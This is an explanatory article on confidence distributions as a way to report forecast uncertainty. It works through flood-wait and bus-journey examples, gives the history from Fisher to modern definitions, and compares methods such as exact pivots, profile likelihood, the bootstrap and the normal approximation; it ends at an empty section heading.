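# Confidence Distributions for Reporting Forecast Uncertainty

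## What a confidence distribution says that a single number or an interval does not

A confidence distribution summarizes the evidence in a set of data about an unknown quantity. It looks like an ordinary probability distribution over the possible values of that quantity, and its percentiles are the limits of confidence intervals at every level. For example, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% interval, and the range from the 25th to the 75th is a 50% interval. Statisticians compute it from the data and a model of how the data arose. They do not need a prior, which is the distribution a Bayesian analyst assigns to the unknown quantity before looking at the data. R. A. Fisher had the idea in 1930 and D. R. Cox was using the name by 1958, but much of the modern theory dates from after 2000. Confidence distributions are useful to forecasters because nearly every forecast depends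 on some quantity that nobody knows exactly, and the distribution shows how uncertain that quantity is.

### Parameters, estimates and repeated samples

Suppose the last five waits between large floods on a river averaged 10 years, and a planner wants a forecast of the next wait. A simple model treats the waits as exponential, which means a flood is equally likely in any year, however long ago the last one came. The model has one unknown number, the long-run average wait. Statisticians call a fixed unknown number like this a parameter. An estimator is a rule for guessing a parameter from data. Here the rule is to take the average of the observed waits, and the resulting guess, 10 years, is the point estimate.

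Five other waits from the same river would probably have had a different average, perhaps 7 years or 14. If we drew five waits from this river again and again, the parameter, which is the river's true long-run average, would stay the same, but the data would change from sample to sample, and so would anything computed from them. Statisticians often judge a method by how well it performs across these repeated samples, nearly all of which are hypothetical.

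A confidence interval is a range computed by a method designed to capture the true parameter in a stated share of repeated samples. Coverage is the share in which the method actually does so. For the five waits, the 95% interval runs from 4.9 to 30.8 years (the next section gives the arithmetic). Another five waits would produce another range, and 95 in every 100 such ranges would contain the river's true average, but nobody can tell whether this one does.

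Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, compared the statistician to someone running a game of chance, who cannot control how the gamblers bet but knows how often the bank will win. He added that the repetitions need not concern the same problem, which matters to professional forecasters. A statistician who uses a valid 99% method on each of a thousand unrelated questions will be right about 99% of the time.

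### What goes missing

A planner given only the forecast "10 years" cannot tell whether it is based on five waits or five hundred. With 500 waits averaging 10 years, the 95% interval would shrink to between 9.2 and 10.9. Statisticians recognized this problem long ago. Neyman remarked that his colleagues very rarely published an estimate without a "±" beside it, and he concluded that they really had in mind a pair of limits.

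In *Confidence distributions and related themes*, Hjort and Schweder (2017) estimated the probability, as of 1 January 2008, that someone would run 100 metres in 9.72 seconds or faster that year. Using 195 fast races from the preceding eight years, they obtained an estimate of 3.4%, with a 90% interval from 0 to 18.9%. Usain Bolt set his first world record that May, and anyone who had seen only the 3.4% would have been more surprised than the data warranted.

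An interval corrects this fault, but it doesn't show which values inside it are more plausible or how far outside it the true value might lie. Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, considered the ordinary 95% interval for the mean of a normal, or bell-shaped, population. He wrote that, in a sense, the mean probably lies near the centre of the interval and is rather unlikely to lie near the ends, and that if it lies outside, it is probably not far outside.

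In the flood example, suppose that a new embankment pays for itself only if floods come, on average, more often than once in 20 years. The 95% interval, from 4.9 to 30.8 years, contains 20, but it also contains 6 and 30, so the planner learns only that the data do not exclude any of them at that level. The full set of intervals gives a much more useful figure, about 11% confidence that the average wait exceeds 20 years. It also places half of the confidence between 8.0 and 14.8 years, a range roughly a quarter as wide as the 95% interval. The 95% level is only a convention, and a reader who prefers an 80% interval cannot work it out from the 95% limits without knowing how the confidence is distributed between them.

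### Stacking the intervals

Cox proposed keeping all the intervals. An invented example with easier arithmetic than the floods shows how they fit together. Five trial runs of a bus route took 44, 48, 50, 52 and 56 minutes, an average of 50. We assume that journey times follow a normal distribution around an unknown long-run mean, μ. The standard deviation of the five runs, which measures how much single runs scatter, is about 4.47 minutes. Dividing it by the square root of five gives the standard error, 2 minutes, which measures how much the average of five runs typically differs from μ.

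In 1908 William Gosset, who published under the name "Student", worked out what can be inferred from such a small sample. Over repeated samples, the difference between μ and the sample average, divided by the standard error, follows the same distribution whatever the true mean and scatter. For five observations, this is Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Gosset could not prove the result, but Fisher did while still an undergraduate, as Schweder and Hjort (2016) recount in *Confidence, likelihood, probability*.

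The ratio falls below 2.13 in 95% of samples. In 95% of samples, then, μ lies below the sample average plus 2.13 standard errors. For these five runs that upper limit is 50 + 2.13 × 2, or 54.3 minutes. The same reasoning works at any level. The ratio falls below 0.74 in 75% of samples, so the 75% upper limit is 51.5 minutes. The 50% limit is 50.0, the 25% limit is 48.5 and the 5% limit is 45.7. Now plot every level, from 0 to 100%, against its limit. The points join into a curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and this curve is the confidence distribution in its cumulative form:

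C(μ) = F₄((μ − 50) / 2)

Here F₄(x) is the share of samples in which Student's ratio falls below x. The same curve also gives two-sided intervals, since the range from the 5% limit to the 95% limit is a 90% interval.

The formal definition does not mention stacking at all. In the version of Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2005), in *Combining information from independent sources through confidence distributions*, a confidence distribution is a function C of the data and of a candidate value for the parameter, and it has to meet two requirements:

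- **Shape.** For each dataset, C is a continuous cumulative distribution function over the possible parameter values. It climbs from 0 to 1 and never falls.
- **Uniformity.** At the true parameter value, C is uniform between 0 and 1 over repeated samples. It lands between 0.1 and 0.2 exactly as often as between 0.8 and 0.9.

Suppose the bus route's true mean is 52 minutes. Each sample of runs gives its own curve C, so the height of the curve at 52 varies from sample to sample. The five runs above give C(52) = 0.81. Another five with the same scatter would give 0.32 if they averaged 53 minutes, and 0.97 if they averaged 47. Over all possible samples, these heights are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

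Because the curve always rises, its height at 52 lies between 0.05 and 0.95 exactly when 52 lies between the curve's 5th and 95th percentiles. That height is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across samples, so the interval between those percentiles contains the true value in 90% of them. The same argument works for any other pair of percentiles, so one curve gives valid intervals at every confidence level.

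The argument also works in reverse. Singh and colleagues start from a complete set of one-sided limits that rise smoothly with the level. They note that C at the true value is at most 0.30 exactly when the true value lies at or below the 30% limit, which happens in 30% of samples. The same holds at every other level, so C at the true value is uniformly distributed. The stacked intervals and the formal definition therefore describe the same object, provided that the limits rise with the level. In some complicated problems they do not, and a 99% upper limit can be lower than the 95% one. Cox wondered whether confidence intervals were satisfactory at all in such cases.

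Uniformity is the harder of the two requirements to meet. In the bus example, replacing Student's t with the normal curve treats the standard error of 2 minutes as exact, although it is estimated from only five runs. The resulting function still rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its 90% interval is a little narrower, from 46.7 to 53.3 minutes. But over repeated samples of five, intervals calculated this way contain the true mean only about 82% of the time. The shortfall shrinks as the sample grows. Singh and colleagues call functions that reach uniformity only as the sample size approaches infinity asymptotic confidence distributions. Many confidence distributions in practical use are of this kind.

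### The bus route drawn three ways

A confidence distribution can be plotted as a cumulative curve, a density or a confidence curve. The density is the slope of the cumulative curve and has the familiar hump. The confidence curve is |1 − 2C|, where C is the height of the cumulative curve. It falls to zero at the midpoint, where C = 0.5, and rises toward 1 on either side. The values for the five bus runs are as follows.

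| Candidate mean (minutes) | Cumulative confidence C | Density | Confidence curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.960 |
| 46 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.884 |
| 48 | 0.187 | 0.107 | 0.626 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.000 |
| 52 | 0.813 | 0.107 | 0.626 |
| 54 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.884 |
| 56 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.960 |

The median estimate is 50 minutes, the value at which C reaches one half. Because of uniformity, this estimate is too high in half of repeated samples and too low in the other half. Singh and colleagues point out that the mean of the distribution and the peak of the density are also reasonable point estimates. All three agree here because the distribution is symmetric. They differ for the floods, where the median estimate is 10.7 years although the five waits average 10.

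Intervals are easiest to read from the confidence curve. In *A First Look at Confidence Distributions*, Rickert describes picking a point on the left branch, taking its height as the confidence level and its horizontal position as the lower limit, then moving straight across to the right branch for the upper limit. On the bus curve, this gives a 90% interval of 45.7 to 54.3 minutes and a 50% interval of 48.5 to 51.5 minutes.

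One-sided p-values can be read from the cumulative curve. Suppose the timetable allows 45 minutes and the operator wonders whether the true mean might be 45 or less. The p-value is the probability that, if the mean were exactly 45, five runs would average at least as many standard errors above it as these did. That probability is 3.3%, which is the height of the cumulative curve at 45. Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Confidence and Likelihood*, describe one-sided p-values in general as cumulative confidences.

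The cumulative curve suits questions about thresholds, such as the planner's 20 years. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) favours the confidence curve as a graphical summary, because its tip marks the median estimate and a lopsided result is easier to spot than on the cumulative curve. The confidence curve can also show cases where the values compatible with the data form two separate ranges, which no single cumulative curve can represent. Not all authors draw it the same way up, so the orientation is worth checking. Thornton and Xie, in *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial inferences using confidence distributions* (2020), plot twice the smaller of C and 1 − C, which turns the valley into a peak of height 1 and puts the 90% interval at height 0.10.

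Confidence curves can also show how results vary across repeated samples. In *Confidence, likelihood, probability*, Schweder and Hjort take the ages at death of 82 men from Roman-era Egypt, which average 34.12 years, and treat them as exponential for illustration. They then simulate five more samples of 82 from an exponential distribution with a true mean of 34.12 and draw a confidence curve for each. Some curves reach their lowest point below the true mean and others above it, and they cross the vertical line at 34.12 at different heights. Over many samples, those heights are almost uniformly distributed, so the interval where the curve lies below 0.90 contains the true mean about 90% of the time.

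### A fixed parameter stays fixed

Under the model, the bus route has one fixed long-run mean, but a confidence distribution drawn as a hump over the possible means can be misread as showing a random mean that spends 90% of its time between 45.7 and 54.3 minutes. Neyman illustrated the distinction with the thousandth decimal of π. He did not know the digit, but it was not a random variable, because no experiment could make it come out differently. He would have said that once a sample has produced the limits 45.7 and 54.3, the probability that μ lies between them is either zero or one, and nobody knows which. The 90% is the share of repeated samples in which the procedure would produce limits that contain μ.

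Suppose a second inspector times five other runs on the same route and gets an average of 53 with the same scatter. The second inspector's confidence distribution is centred on 53, and the first's on 50. These are estimates of μ from different runs, so they disagree no more than two sample averages do. They would contradict each other if each described how μ varies.

According to Singh and Xie (2012), a point estimator uses one point, computed from the data, to estimate the parameter, an interval uses two, and a confidence distribution uses a whole distribution. That distribution is an estimate, as the interval's endpoints are, and not a distribution that the parameter itself has. Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2007), in *Confidence distribution (CD)*, compare it to a compass needle, because at any wrong value of the parameter it tends to put more of its weight on the side where the true value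 lies, while at the true value it favours neither side. The later comparison with Bayesian methods covers the separate dispute over whether 90% confidence can be treated as a 90% degree of belief in the result at hand.

### From Fisher to the modern definition

The idea began as an attack on Bayesian practice. For more than a century, statisticians who wanted a distribution for an unknown parameter had used "inverse probability", which meant assuming that all values were equally likely beforehand and then updating on the data. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, objected that this assumption was arbitrary. If all values of a probability are equally likely, the values of the corresponding odds are not, though an analyst who knows nothing about one surely knows nothing about the other. Fisher thought the method had survived because its critics had nothing to replace it with.

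Fisher's replacement was the fiducial argument, which he illustrated with a correlation computed from four pairs of observations. If the sample correlation is 0.99, his table gives a "fiducial 5 per cent value" of about 0.765 for the true correlation. The true value can be below 0.765 only if the sample correlation has exceeded the 95% point of its sampling distribution, which happens once in 20 samples. Repeating this for the other percentages gives a full distribution for the true correlation without using a prior.

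At this stage, Fisher was careful to say that the 5% referred to all samples of four, each with its own computed limit. He wrote that one could invent a prior under which the probability of a true correlation below 0.765 was 10%, and he saw no contradiction between the two figures. The 10% would refer to populations drawn at random from the prior, and only to those samples whose correlation was exactly 0.99.

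Neyman built his confidence intervals on this work from 1934 onwards and showed that they could be read from fiducial distributions. He preferred the word "confidence" because he regarded a parameter as a state of nature, not the outcome of a chance experiment. Fisher, by contrast, treated fiducial distributions for several parameters at once after 1935 as if they obeyed the ordinary rules of probability, and critics showed that this works only in special cases. The controversy lasted until his death in 1962 and damaged the subject's reputation.

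In 1958, Cox thought it was largely a matter of presentation that the fiducial method yielded a distribution and the confidence method yielded one interval at a time. He saw no reason not to work with "confidence distributions" made from intervals at all levels. He expected Neyman's side to object that the distribution is unnecessary, and possibly invalid, if the aim is a rule that is right in a fixed share of cases. Cox replied that the aim was to measure how uncertain different values of the parameter are in light of the data, and that the long-run frequency gave this measure a concrete meaning. He also noted that people who quote a 95% and a 99% interval side by side are already part of the way to reporting a confidence distribution.

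Few took up the suggestion for decades. Singh and colleagues suspect that statisticians were put off by the link with what many call "Fisher's biggest blunder", and that nobody had looked seriously at what the tool could do in practice. Schweder and Hjort revived it in 2002, defining an exact confidence distribution by its uniformity at the true parameter. They had come to the idea when the International Whaling Commission needed a substitute for a disputed Bayesian estimate of the number of bowhead whales off Alaska. Singh, Xie and Strawderman reached the same definition independently, from the stacked one-sided limits, and in their 2005 paper they used it to pool the results of separate studies, with one confidence distribution from each.

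## Building a confidence distribution from an estimator

Suppose the five waits between floods were 2, 5, 8, 13 and 22 years, which average 10 years. We can turn this estimate into a distribution by calculating, for each candidate value of the long-run average θ, the probability that five waits would average more than 10 years. This probability is about 1 in 4,000 if θ is 3 years and 97% if θ is 30 years. It rises from 0 to 1 as θ increases, and this function of θ is the confidence distribution.

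Schweder and Hjort warn against confusing this curve with the sampling distribution of the estimator, which fixes θ and describes how the estimate varies from sample to sample. The confidence distribution keeps the estimate at 10 and varies θ. The methods below differ in how they calculate the shares and are listed in order of preference, starting with the one that needs no approximation.

### Exact pivots

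The simplest case is a single wait, which Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, use as their first example. Under the exponential model, the probability of a wait longer than t years is exp(−t/θ), so that

C(θ) = exp(−t/θ)

One wait of 10 years would give a 90% interval from 3.3 to 195 years.

With five waits, the calculation relies on a pivot, a function of the data and the parameter whose distribution is the same whatever the parameter's true value. Dividing a wait by θ gives a quantity that averages 1 on every river. Twice this quantity follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. (A chi-square variable is a sum of squared independent standard normal variables, and its degrees of freedom count the squares.) Adding up all five gives 10 degrees of freedom. The pivot is therefore

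2n × estimate/θ = 2 × 5 × 10/θ = 100/θ

If F is the cumulative distribution function of the pivot, then C(θ) is F evaluated at the pivot when the pivot increases with θ, and 1 minus that value when it decreases. Here the pivot decreases, so C(θ) is the probability that a chi-square variable with 10 degrees of freedom exceeds 100/θ.

Such a variable lies between 3.94 and 18.31 in 90% of samples. The pivot 100/θ is within these limits exactly when θ is between 100/18.31 and 100/3.94, so the 90% interval runs from 5.5 to 25.4 years. The 95% limits of the chi-square distribution, 3.25 and 20.48, give the interval quoted earlier, 4.9 to 30.8 years. The distribution's median, 9.34, gives the median estimate of 10.7 years.

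All this assumes that the waits are independent and exponential with the same average. The width of the interval also depends on which statistic goes into the pivot. The shortest of the five waits, 2 years, has an exact pivot too, but it gives a 90% interval from 3.3 to 195 years, as wide as the one from a single wait of 10 years. The interval based on the total also has correct coverage and is narrower, so it is the better choice. Schweder and Hjort proved that in well-behaved models with one parameter, no statistic gives a confidence distribution with less spread around the true value than a sufficient statistic, which retains everything in the data that bears on the parameter. For exponential waits, the total is sufficient, so the individual waits don't matter once we know that they add up to 50.

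An analyst who doubts the exponential model can still get exact intervals for the median wait instead of the average. The median is outside the range of the data only if all five waits fall on the same side of it. Each wait is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so this happens in 1 sample in 16. The range from 2 to 22 years is therefore a 93.75% interval, and similar reasoning makes 5 to 13 years a 62.5% interval. Hjort and Schweder apply this method to the birthweights of about a thousand babies born in Oslo, where the larger sample gives a much finer set of confidence levels.

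### Profile likelihood

Most models have no exact pivot, and the usual substitute is the likelihood. The likelihood of a candidate value is the probability density that the model gives to the observed data if that value is true. For the floods, its logarithm is

ℓ(θ) = −5 ln θ − 50/θ

This is highest at θ = 10. The deviance is twice the drop from that maximum:

D(θ) = 2[ℓ(10) − ℓ(θ)] = 10[10/θ − 1 − ln(10/θ)]

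Samuel Wilks proved that in large samples from regular models, the deviance at the true value approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom. The height of the confidence curve at θ is therefore the probability that a variable with this distribution falls below D(θ). That probability is 90% when D(θ) is 2.71, so the 90% interval, from 5.2 to 23.1 years, contains every θ with a deviance below 2.71.

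When the model has other unknowns, called nuisance parameters, the analyst takes each candidate value of the parameter of interest and sets the nuisance parameters to the values that make the data most probable. This produces the profile likelihood, and the remaining steps are the same. In the bus example, the nuisance parameter is the scatter of single journeys.

The likelihood method preserves any asymmetry in the evidence, and it gives equivalent answers whether the analyst works with the average wait or with floods per century. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* reports that the method is typically better calibrated than the normal approximation. The sample must be large enough for Wilks's theorem to hold approximately, and the true value must not be near a boundary of its possible range.

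Singh and colleagues proved that, in large samples, a likelihood rescaled so that the area under it is 1 can be treated as a confidence density. With five waits, this method gives an interval from 6.4 to 36.6 years, which is far too high; the pivot gives 5.5 to 25.4 years. This error arises because the area under a curve depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Plotting the likelihood against the logarithm of θ before rescaling gives exactly the pivot's interval, but an analyst would have to know beforehand that the logarithm was the right scale.

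### The bootstrap

The bootstrap uses simulation instead of algebra. In the parametric version, a computer draws five waits from an exponential distribution with the fitted average of 10 years, records their average, and repeats this thousands of times. The percentile method, the simplest way to get an interval, takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated averages, which are 3.9 and 18.3 years for the floods.

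That interval is too low. According to the exact distribution, 14% of the confidence lies above 18.3 years and only 0.5% below 3.9, instead of 5% on each side. This happens because the percentile method uses the sampling distribution at θ = 10 as if it were the confidence distribution. Every simulated sample comes from a river with an average wait of 10 years, where averages of five waits have a standard deviation of about 4.5 years. On a river with an average wait of 25 years, the standard deviation would be about 11, and five waits averaging only 10 would be much less surprising than the simulation suggests.

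Cui and Xie (2021) state in *Confidence Distribution and Distribution Estimation for Modern Statistical Inference* that the simulated distribution can serve directly as an approximate confidence distribution when the estimator, suitably scaled, has a symmetric distribution in large samples. Averages meet this condition once the sample is large enough, but averages of five exponentially distributed waiting times are still strongly skewed.

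The repair is to bootstrap the ratio of the estimate to the parameter, which takes four steps:

1. Simulate five waits from the fitted exponential distribution and average them.
2. Divide the simulated average by 10, the value of θ used in the simulation.
3. Repeat many times and find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ratio, which are 0.394 and 1.831.
4. Divide the actual estimate, 10 years, by each of these percentiles.

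The result is 5.5 to 25.4 years, which is the exact interval apart from simulation error. The method works because the ratio is a pivot, so its distribution is the same at θ = 10 as at every other θ. Dividing by the ratio in the last step also puts the limits on the correct sides. If the estimate of 10 years is only 0.394 of the true average, the true average is 25.4 years, so the low percentile of the ratio gives the upper limit. The percentile method instead multiplies 10 by 0.394 and uses the result as the lower limit.

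Bootstrapping the difference between the estimate and the parameter does not help, because the spread of the difference grows with θ. The resulting interval is 1.7 to 16.1 years. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, recalculated for each simulated sample, works much better. This is the bootstrap-t method, which Singh and colleagues list among those whose errors approach zero quickly as the sample grows. For the floods, it gives the exact interval, because the standard error is the estimate divided by √5, so the whole expression depends only on the ratio of estimate to parameter.

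For problems where no one can guess a suitable ratio, the statistician Bradley Efron devised a correction to the percentiles themselves. Schweder and Hjort turn it into a formula for a confidence distribution:

C(θ) = Φ( w/(1 + aw) − b ), where w = Φ⁻¹(G(θ)) − b

G is the cumulative distribution of the simulated estimates, and Φ is that of the standard normal. The constant b corrects for bias and is calculated from the share of simulated estimates that fall below the actual one. For the floods, this share is 56%, so b is about 0.15. The constant a, called the acceleration, allows the estimator's spread to change with the parameter. It is one sixth of the skewness of the slope of the log-likelihood, which is also about 0.15 here. With these two constants, the misplaced percentile interval becomes 5.5 to 25.4 years, which matches the exact interval to the nearest tenth of a year.

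This correction can go wrong if the estimator is seriously biased. *Bootstrap Inference in Nonlinear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) describes how the method can treat a rightward shift caused by bias as skewness and move the interval too far left. An analyst should remove a known bias before applying the correction.

So far the simulated waits have come from the exponential model. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes a version that draws each new sample from the data instead, taking as many values as there are observations and allowing repeats. The five waits can produce 3,125 equally likely samples, and the middle 90% of their averages lie between 5.0 and 15.6 years. This interval is a little more than half as wide as the exact one, partly because no resample can contain a wait longer than 22 years. *What Teachers Should Know about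 the Bootstrap* (2014) notes that resampling also makes the standard error too small in small samples generally, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), or 0.89 for five observations.

### The normal approximation

The last recipe needs only an estimate and its standard error. If the estimator is roughly normal, then

C(θ) = Φ((θ − estimate)/standard error)

For exponential waits, the standard error is the estimate divided by √n, or 4.47 years here. The 90% interval is 10 ± 1.645 × 4.47, which runs from 2.6 to 17.4 years. This curve puts 1.3% of its confidence on negative average waits, which are impossible.

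The four recipes give the following answers for the same five waits. The last column returns to the embankment and its 20-year threshold.

| Recipe | 90% interval (years) | Confidence that the average wait exceeds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pivot | 5.5 to 25.4 | 11% |
| Likelihood | 5.2 to 23.1 | 8% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 3.9 to 18.3 | 3% |
| Normal | 2.6 to 17.4 | 1% |

A planner who used the normal approximation would assign a 1-in-100 chance to an outcome whose chance should be about 1 in 9. A later section gives the actual coverage of each interval.

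The normal recipe also depends on the scale. It gives 4.8 to 20.9 years when applied to the logarithm of the average wait, which is a clear improvement, but 5.8 to 37.8 years when applied to the number of floods per year and then converted back. The same problem affects the delta method, which finds the standard error of a complicated function of the estimates by approximating the function with a straight line. Schweder and Hjort describe the resulting confidence distributions as correct only to first order, with coverage errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times the data.

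With enough data, the choice between the exact and normal intervals hardly matters. If 500 waits averaged 10 years, the exact interval would be 9.3 to 10.8 years and the normal one 9.3 to 10.7.

### Counts and the half-correction

Suppose the planner had instead decided to watch the river for 50 years and had counted five floods. A count is a whole number, so the height of the curve at the true parameter can take only certain values and cannot be exactly uniform between 0 and 1. No exact confidence distribution exists for such data unless the analyst adds artificial randomness.

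The usual remedy is the half-correction, which counts half the probability of the observed outcome. Let m = 50/θ be the expected number of floods in 50 years, and let N be a count from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean m. Then

C(m) = P(N > 5) + ½P(N = 5)

The 90% interval for m is 2.2 to 9.9 floods, which corresponds to an average wait between 5.0 and 22.6 years.

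This differs from the 5.5 to 25.4 years found earlier, although both plans produced five floods in 50 years. Under one plan, the planner waited for the fifth flood, so the length of the record was random, while under the other the length was fixed and the number of floods was random. The two likelihoods are identical, and two Bayesian analyses with the same prior would give the same posterior. Schweder and Hjort use a similar pair of experiments to show that a confidence distribution depends on how the data were collected as well as on the likelihood. The analyst must therefore know and report the rule that ended data collection.

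An analyst who needs guaranteed coverage can use two curves, as Cui and Xie do for a success rate. One uses P(N > 5) and the other uses P(N ≥ 5), and each errs in a known direction. Taking the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits gives an interval from 4.8 to 25.4 years, which has at least 90% coverage whatever the true average. The half-corrected curve, which is the average of the two, gives a narrower interval, but its coverage is only approximately 90%.

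The likelihood recipe comes close to the half-correction without any adjustment. Its interval of 5.2 to 23.1 years is nearer to the half-corrected interval for the count than to the exact interval for the waits. *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this happens because a discrete cumulative distribution jumps at each possible count, and the smooth approximation passes through the middle of the jump at the observed count. The paper also notes that the correction has no unique version when the data consist of two counts, because there is no longer a single threshold to shift by half a step.

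### Bartlett's correction

In small samples the deviance tends to be a little larger than the chi-square distribution allows. Maurice Bartlett's remedy was to rescale it so that its average is right. A chi-square variable with 1 degree of freedom averages 1, so the corrected deviance is

D′(θ) = D(θ)/E[D(θ)]

where E[D(θ)] is the average deviance when θ is the true value. According to *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018), the remaining error shrinks in proportion to n to the power −3/2, much faster than that of the normal recipe.

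For five exponential waits, the divisor is 1.033 and the corrected interval runs from 5.1 to 23.5 years. It still differs from the exact interval of 5.5 to 25.4 because a likelihood interval ends at two values with equal likelihood, whereas the pivot interval leaves equal confidence on each side. Under the exact distribution, the corrected interval leaves out 3.5% below and 6.5% above, which add up to the required 10%. The pivot is still the better choice for a planner who cares mainly about the upper limit.

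The correction matters more when there are nuisance parameters to estimate. For the five bus runs, the uncorrected profile likelihood gives a 90% interval of 46.6 to 53.4 minutes, narrower than the exact interval of 45.7 to 54.3. The divisor is 1.40, and the corrected interval matches the exact one to the nearest tenth of a minute. For the sprint-record forecast, which used 195 races, Hjort and Schweder found a divisor of 1.07, and the correction barely changed the curve.

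In these two small examples, a formula gives the divisor. *Higher-order asymptotic corrections and their application to the Gamma Variance Model* (2023) points out that in many realistic problems the divisor cannot be computed exactly and may depend on the unknown nuisance parameters. The analyst then has to approximate it, or estimate it by simulating many datasets from the fitted model and averaging their deviances.

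### Parameters with a boundary

Some parameters cannot be negative but may have a true value at or near zero. These are difficult to handle when a negative value would fit the data best. An average wait must also be positive, but that boundary causes no trouble because an average close to zero would make the observed waits practically impossible.

Particle physicists regularly estimate quantities that cannot be negative. A detector counts events, most of which come from known processes, and physicists want to know how many come from something new. If the known background is about 30 events and the detector records only 20, the best-fitting number of new events is −10. In *Likelihood-Based Confidence Curves for Bounded Parameters*, Reiersrud, Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of dealing with this. The approach they call naïve lets the estimate go negative, computes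 the interval as usual and then cuts off the part below zero. The alternative restricts the estimate to zero or more from the start.

In the example, the background measurement is 30 with a standard error of 1. The naïve 95% interval for the new signal runs from 0 to 0.26 events, and at every confidence level below 94% the interval is empty after the cut. The method's coverage over repeated samples is still close to the stated level. But a physicist who has run an expensive experiment cannot do much with an empty interval, or with a very short one that looks precise because of an unlucky count.

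The restricted estimate avoids empty intervals at confidence levels of 50% and above, but the deviance no longer follows the chi-square distribution when the true signal is at or near zero. If the true signal is zero and the measurement error is normal, the unrestricted estimate falls below zero in half of all samples. In those samples, the restricted estimate is zero, the true value, so the deviance is also zero. In the other half, the deviance follows a chi-square distribution. When the true signal is far above zero, the deviance follows the usual chi-square distribution.

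A confidence curve needs the distribution at every candidate value, including those in between. Write δ for the distance from the candidate to the boundary, measured in standard errors. For a normal estimate, the probability that the deviance is at most t is

- the ordinary chi-square probability, if t is less than δ²
- Φ(√t) − Φ(−(t + δ²)/(2δ)), if t is δ² or more.

This formula for one parameter was already known. Reiersrud and colleagues used it in confidence curves and derived the corresponding distributions for two parameters, one or both of which may have a boundary. They also give a simpler approximation that needs only standard functions. For the count of 20, their 95% interval for the signal runs from 0 to 3.77 events, which is much more believable than 0 to 0.26.

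In simulations with a normal measurement, the corrected intervals were slightly wider on average than the naïve ones when the true value was at zero or a quarter of a standard error above it. They were shorter when the true value was between half a standard error and two standard errors above zero, and by five standard errors the two methods agreed. The theory assumes that the unrestricted estimate is close to normal, and it does not yet cover nuisance parameters that have boundaries of their own.

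A confidence distribution can also have a lump at the boundary. Hjort and Schweder examined how much the growth rate of life expectancy since 1960 differs between Norway, Sweden and Denmark. For men, the distribution for this spread places 60% of its confidence at exactly zero, and the 90% interval runs from 0 to 0.060 years of life per calendar year. The lump breaks the rule that a confidence distribution must be continuous, but it is informative because it indicates that the data give little reason to think the countries' rates differ at all.

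### Several parameters at once

A confidence distribution for a single parameter carries over to any function of it that only increases or only decreases. For example, the chance of a decade without a flood is exp(−10/θ), so substituting the limits for θ, 5.5 and 25.4 years, gives limits of 16% and 67% for that chance.

A confidence distribution is harder to build for a quantity that combines several parameters. Suppose a second river has also had five waits, averaging 20 years, and the planner wants the ratio of the two long-run averages. This ratio has an exact pivot, because each estimate divided by its own parameter has a known distribution, and the ratio of these scaled estimates follows an F distribution with 10 and 10 degrees of freedom. The estimated ratio is 2, and the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 6.0. Because the interval includes 1, the data do not show which river floods more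 often. The difference between the two averages has no such pivot, so the planner would have to go back to the profile likelihood.

A convenient way to calculate any combination of the two parameters is to draw random values from their confidence distributions, as Bayesian analysts do with a posterior. This gives the exact answer for the ratio, because the logarithm of a ratio is the difference of two logarithms, and Singh and colleagues show that joint confidence distributions of a suitable kind carry over to weighted sums of the parameters. For other functions, they guarantee a valid result only in large samples.

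The failure can be serious, as in the length problem described by Hjort and Schweder. An analyst has one noisy measurement of each coordinate of a point and wants the point's distance from the origin. The noise tends to make the measured distance too large. Drawing random points around the measured one adds the same amount of noise again, so the resulting distribution overstates the distance, and the error grows with the number of coordinates. The same problem arises in estimating the distance between two satellites. A valid answer requires a confidence distribution built for the distance itself.

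Sometimes the analyst can remove the nuisance parameters. Hjort and Schweder reanalysed six trials of the drug lidocaine in heart-attack patients to estimate the factor by which the drug multiplied the risk of death. Each trial had its own underlying death rate, so there were six nuisance parameters. Given the total number of deaths in a trial, the split between treated and untreated patients depends only on that factor. They based the confidence distribution on this split, with a half-correction because deaths are counts. The estimated factor was 1.73, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 3.03. They cite a theorem that no other confidence distribution performs better for models of this form.

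In other problems, such as estimating the ratio of two regression coefficients when the denominator might be zero, no proper confidence distribution exists. Schweder and Hjort cite a study of how heavily interest rates should weigh in an index of Norwegian monetary conditions, where the 95% interval ran from zero to infinity. They call this an embarrassing conceptual problem, since an interval that contains every possible value is certain to be right and it is odd to attach 95% to it. Even so, the method that produces such intervals did much better than the delta method in a simulation study they cite, which estimated the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady. The delta method always returns a finite interval, even when the data don't support one.

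### Which recipe to use

| Situation | Recipe |
|---|---|
| A standard model with a known pivot, such as a normal mean or an exponential wait | The exact pivot, using a sufficient statistic |
| A model with a likelihood but no pivot | Profile likelihood, with Bartlett's correction if the sample is small or there are many nuisance parameters |
| A model that is easier to simulate than to analyse | A bootstrap of the ratio, or of the difference divided by its standard error |
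| A large sample, or a published estimate with only a standard error | The normal approximation, on the log scale if the quantity must be positive |
| Small counts | The half-correction, or the two bracketing curves if coverage must not fall below the stated level |
| A best-fitting value near or beyond a boundary | The likelihood with the boundary-corrected distribution |
| Doubt about the shape of the model | Intervals for the median from the ordered data |

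If two methods suit the problem, both curves are worth drawing. Close agreement suggests that the approximations are adequate, although both methods may rely on the same faulty model. If the curves differ as much as they do for the five floods, the sample is too small to trust the cruder method.

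## Reporting lopsided uncertainty

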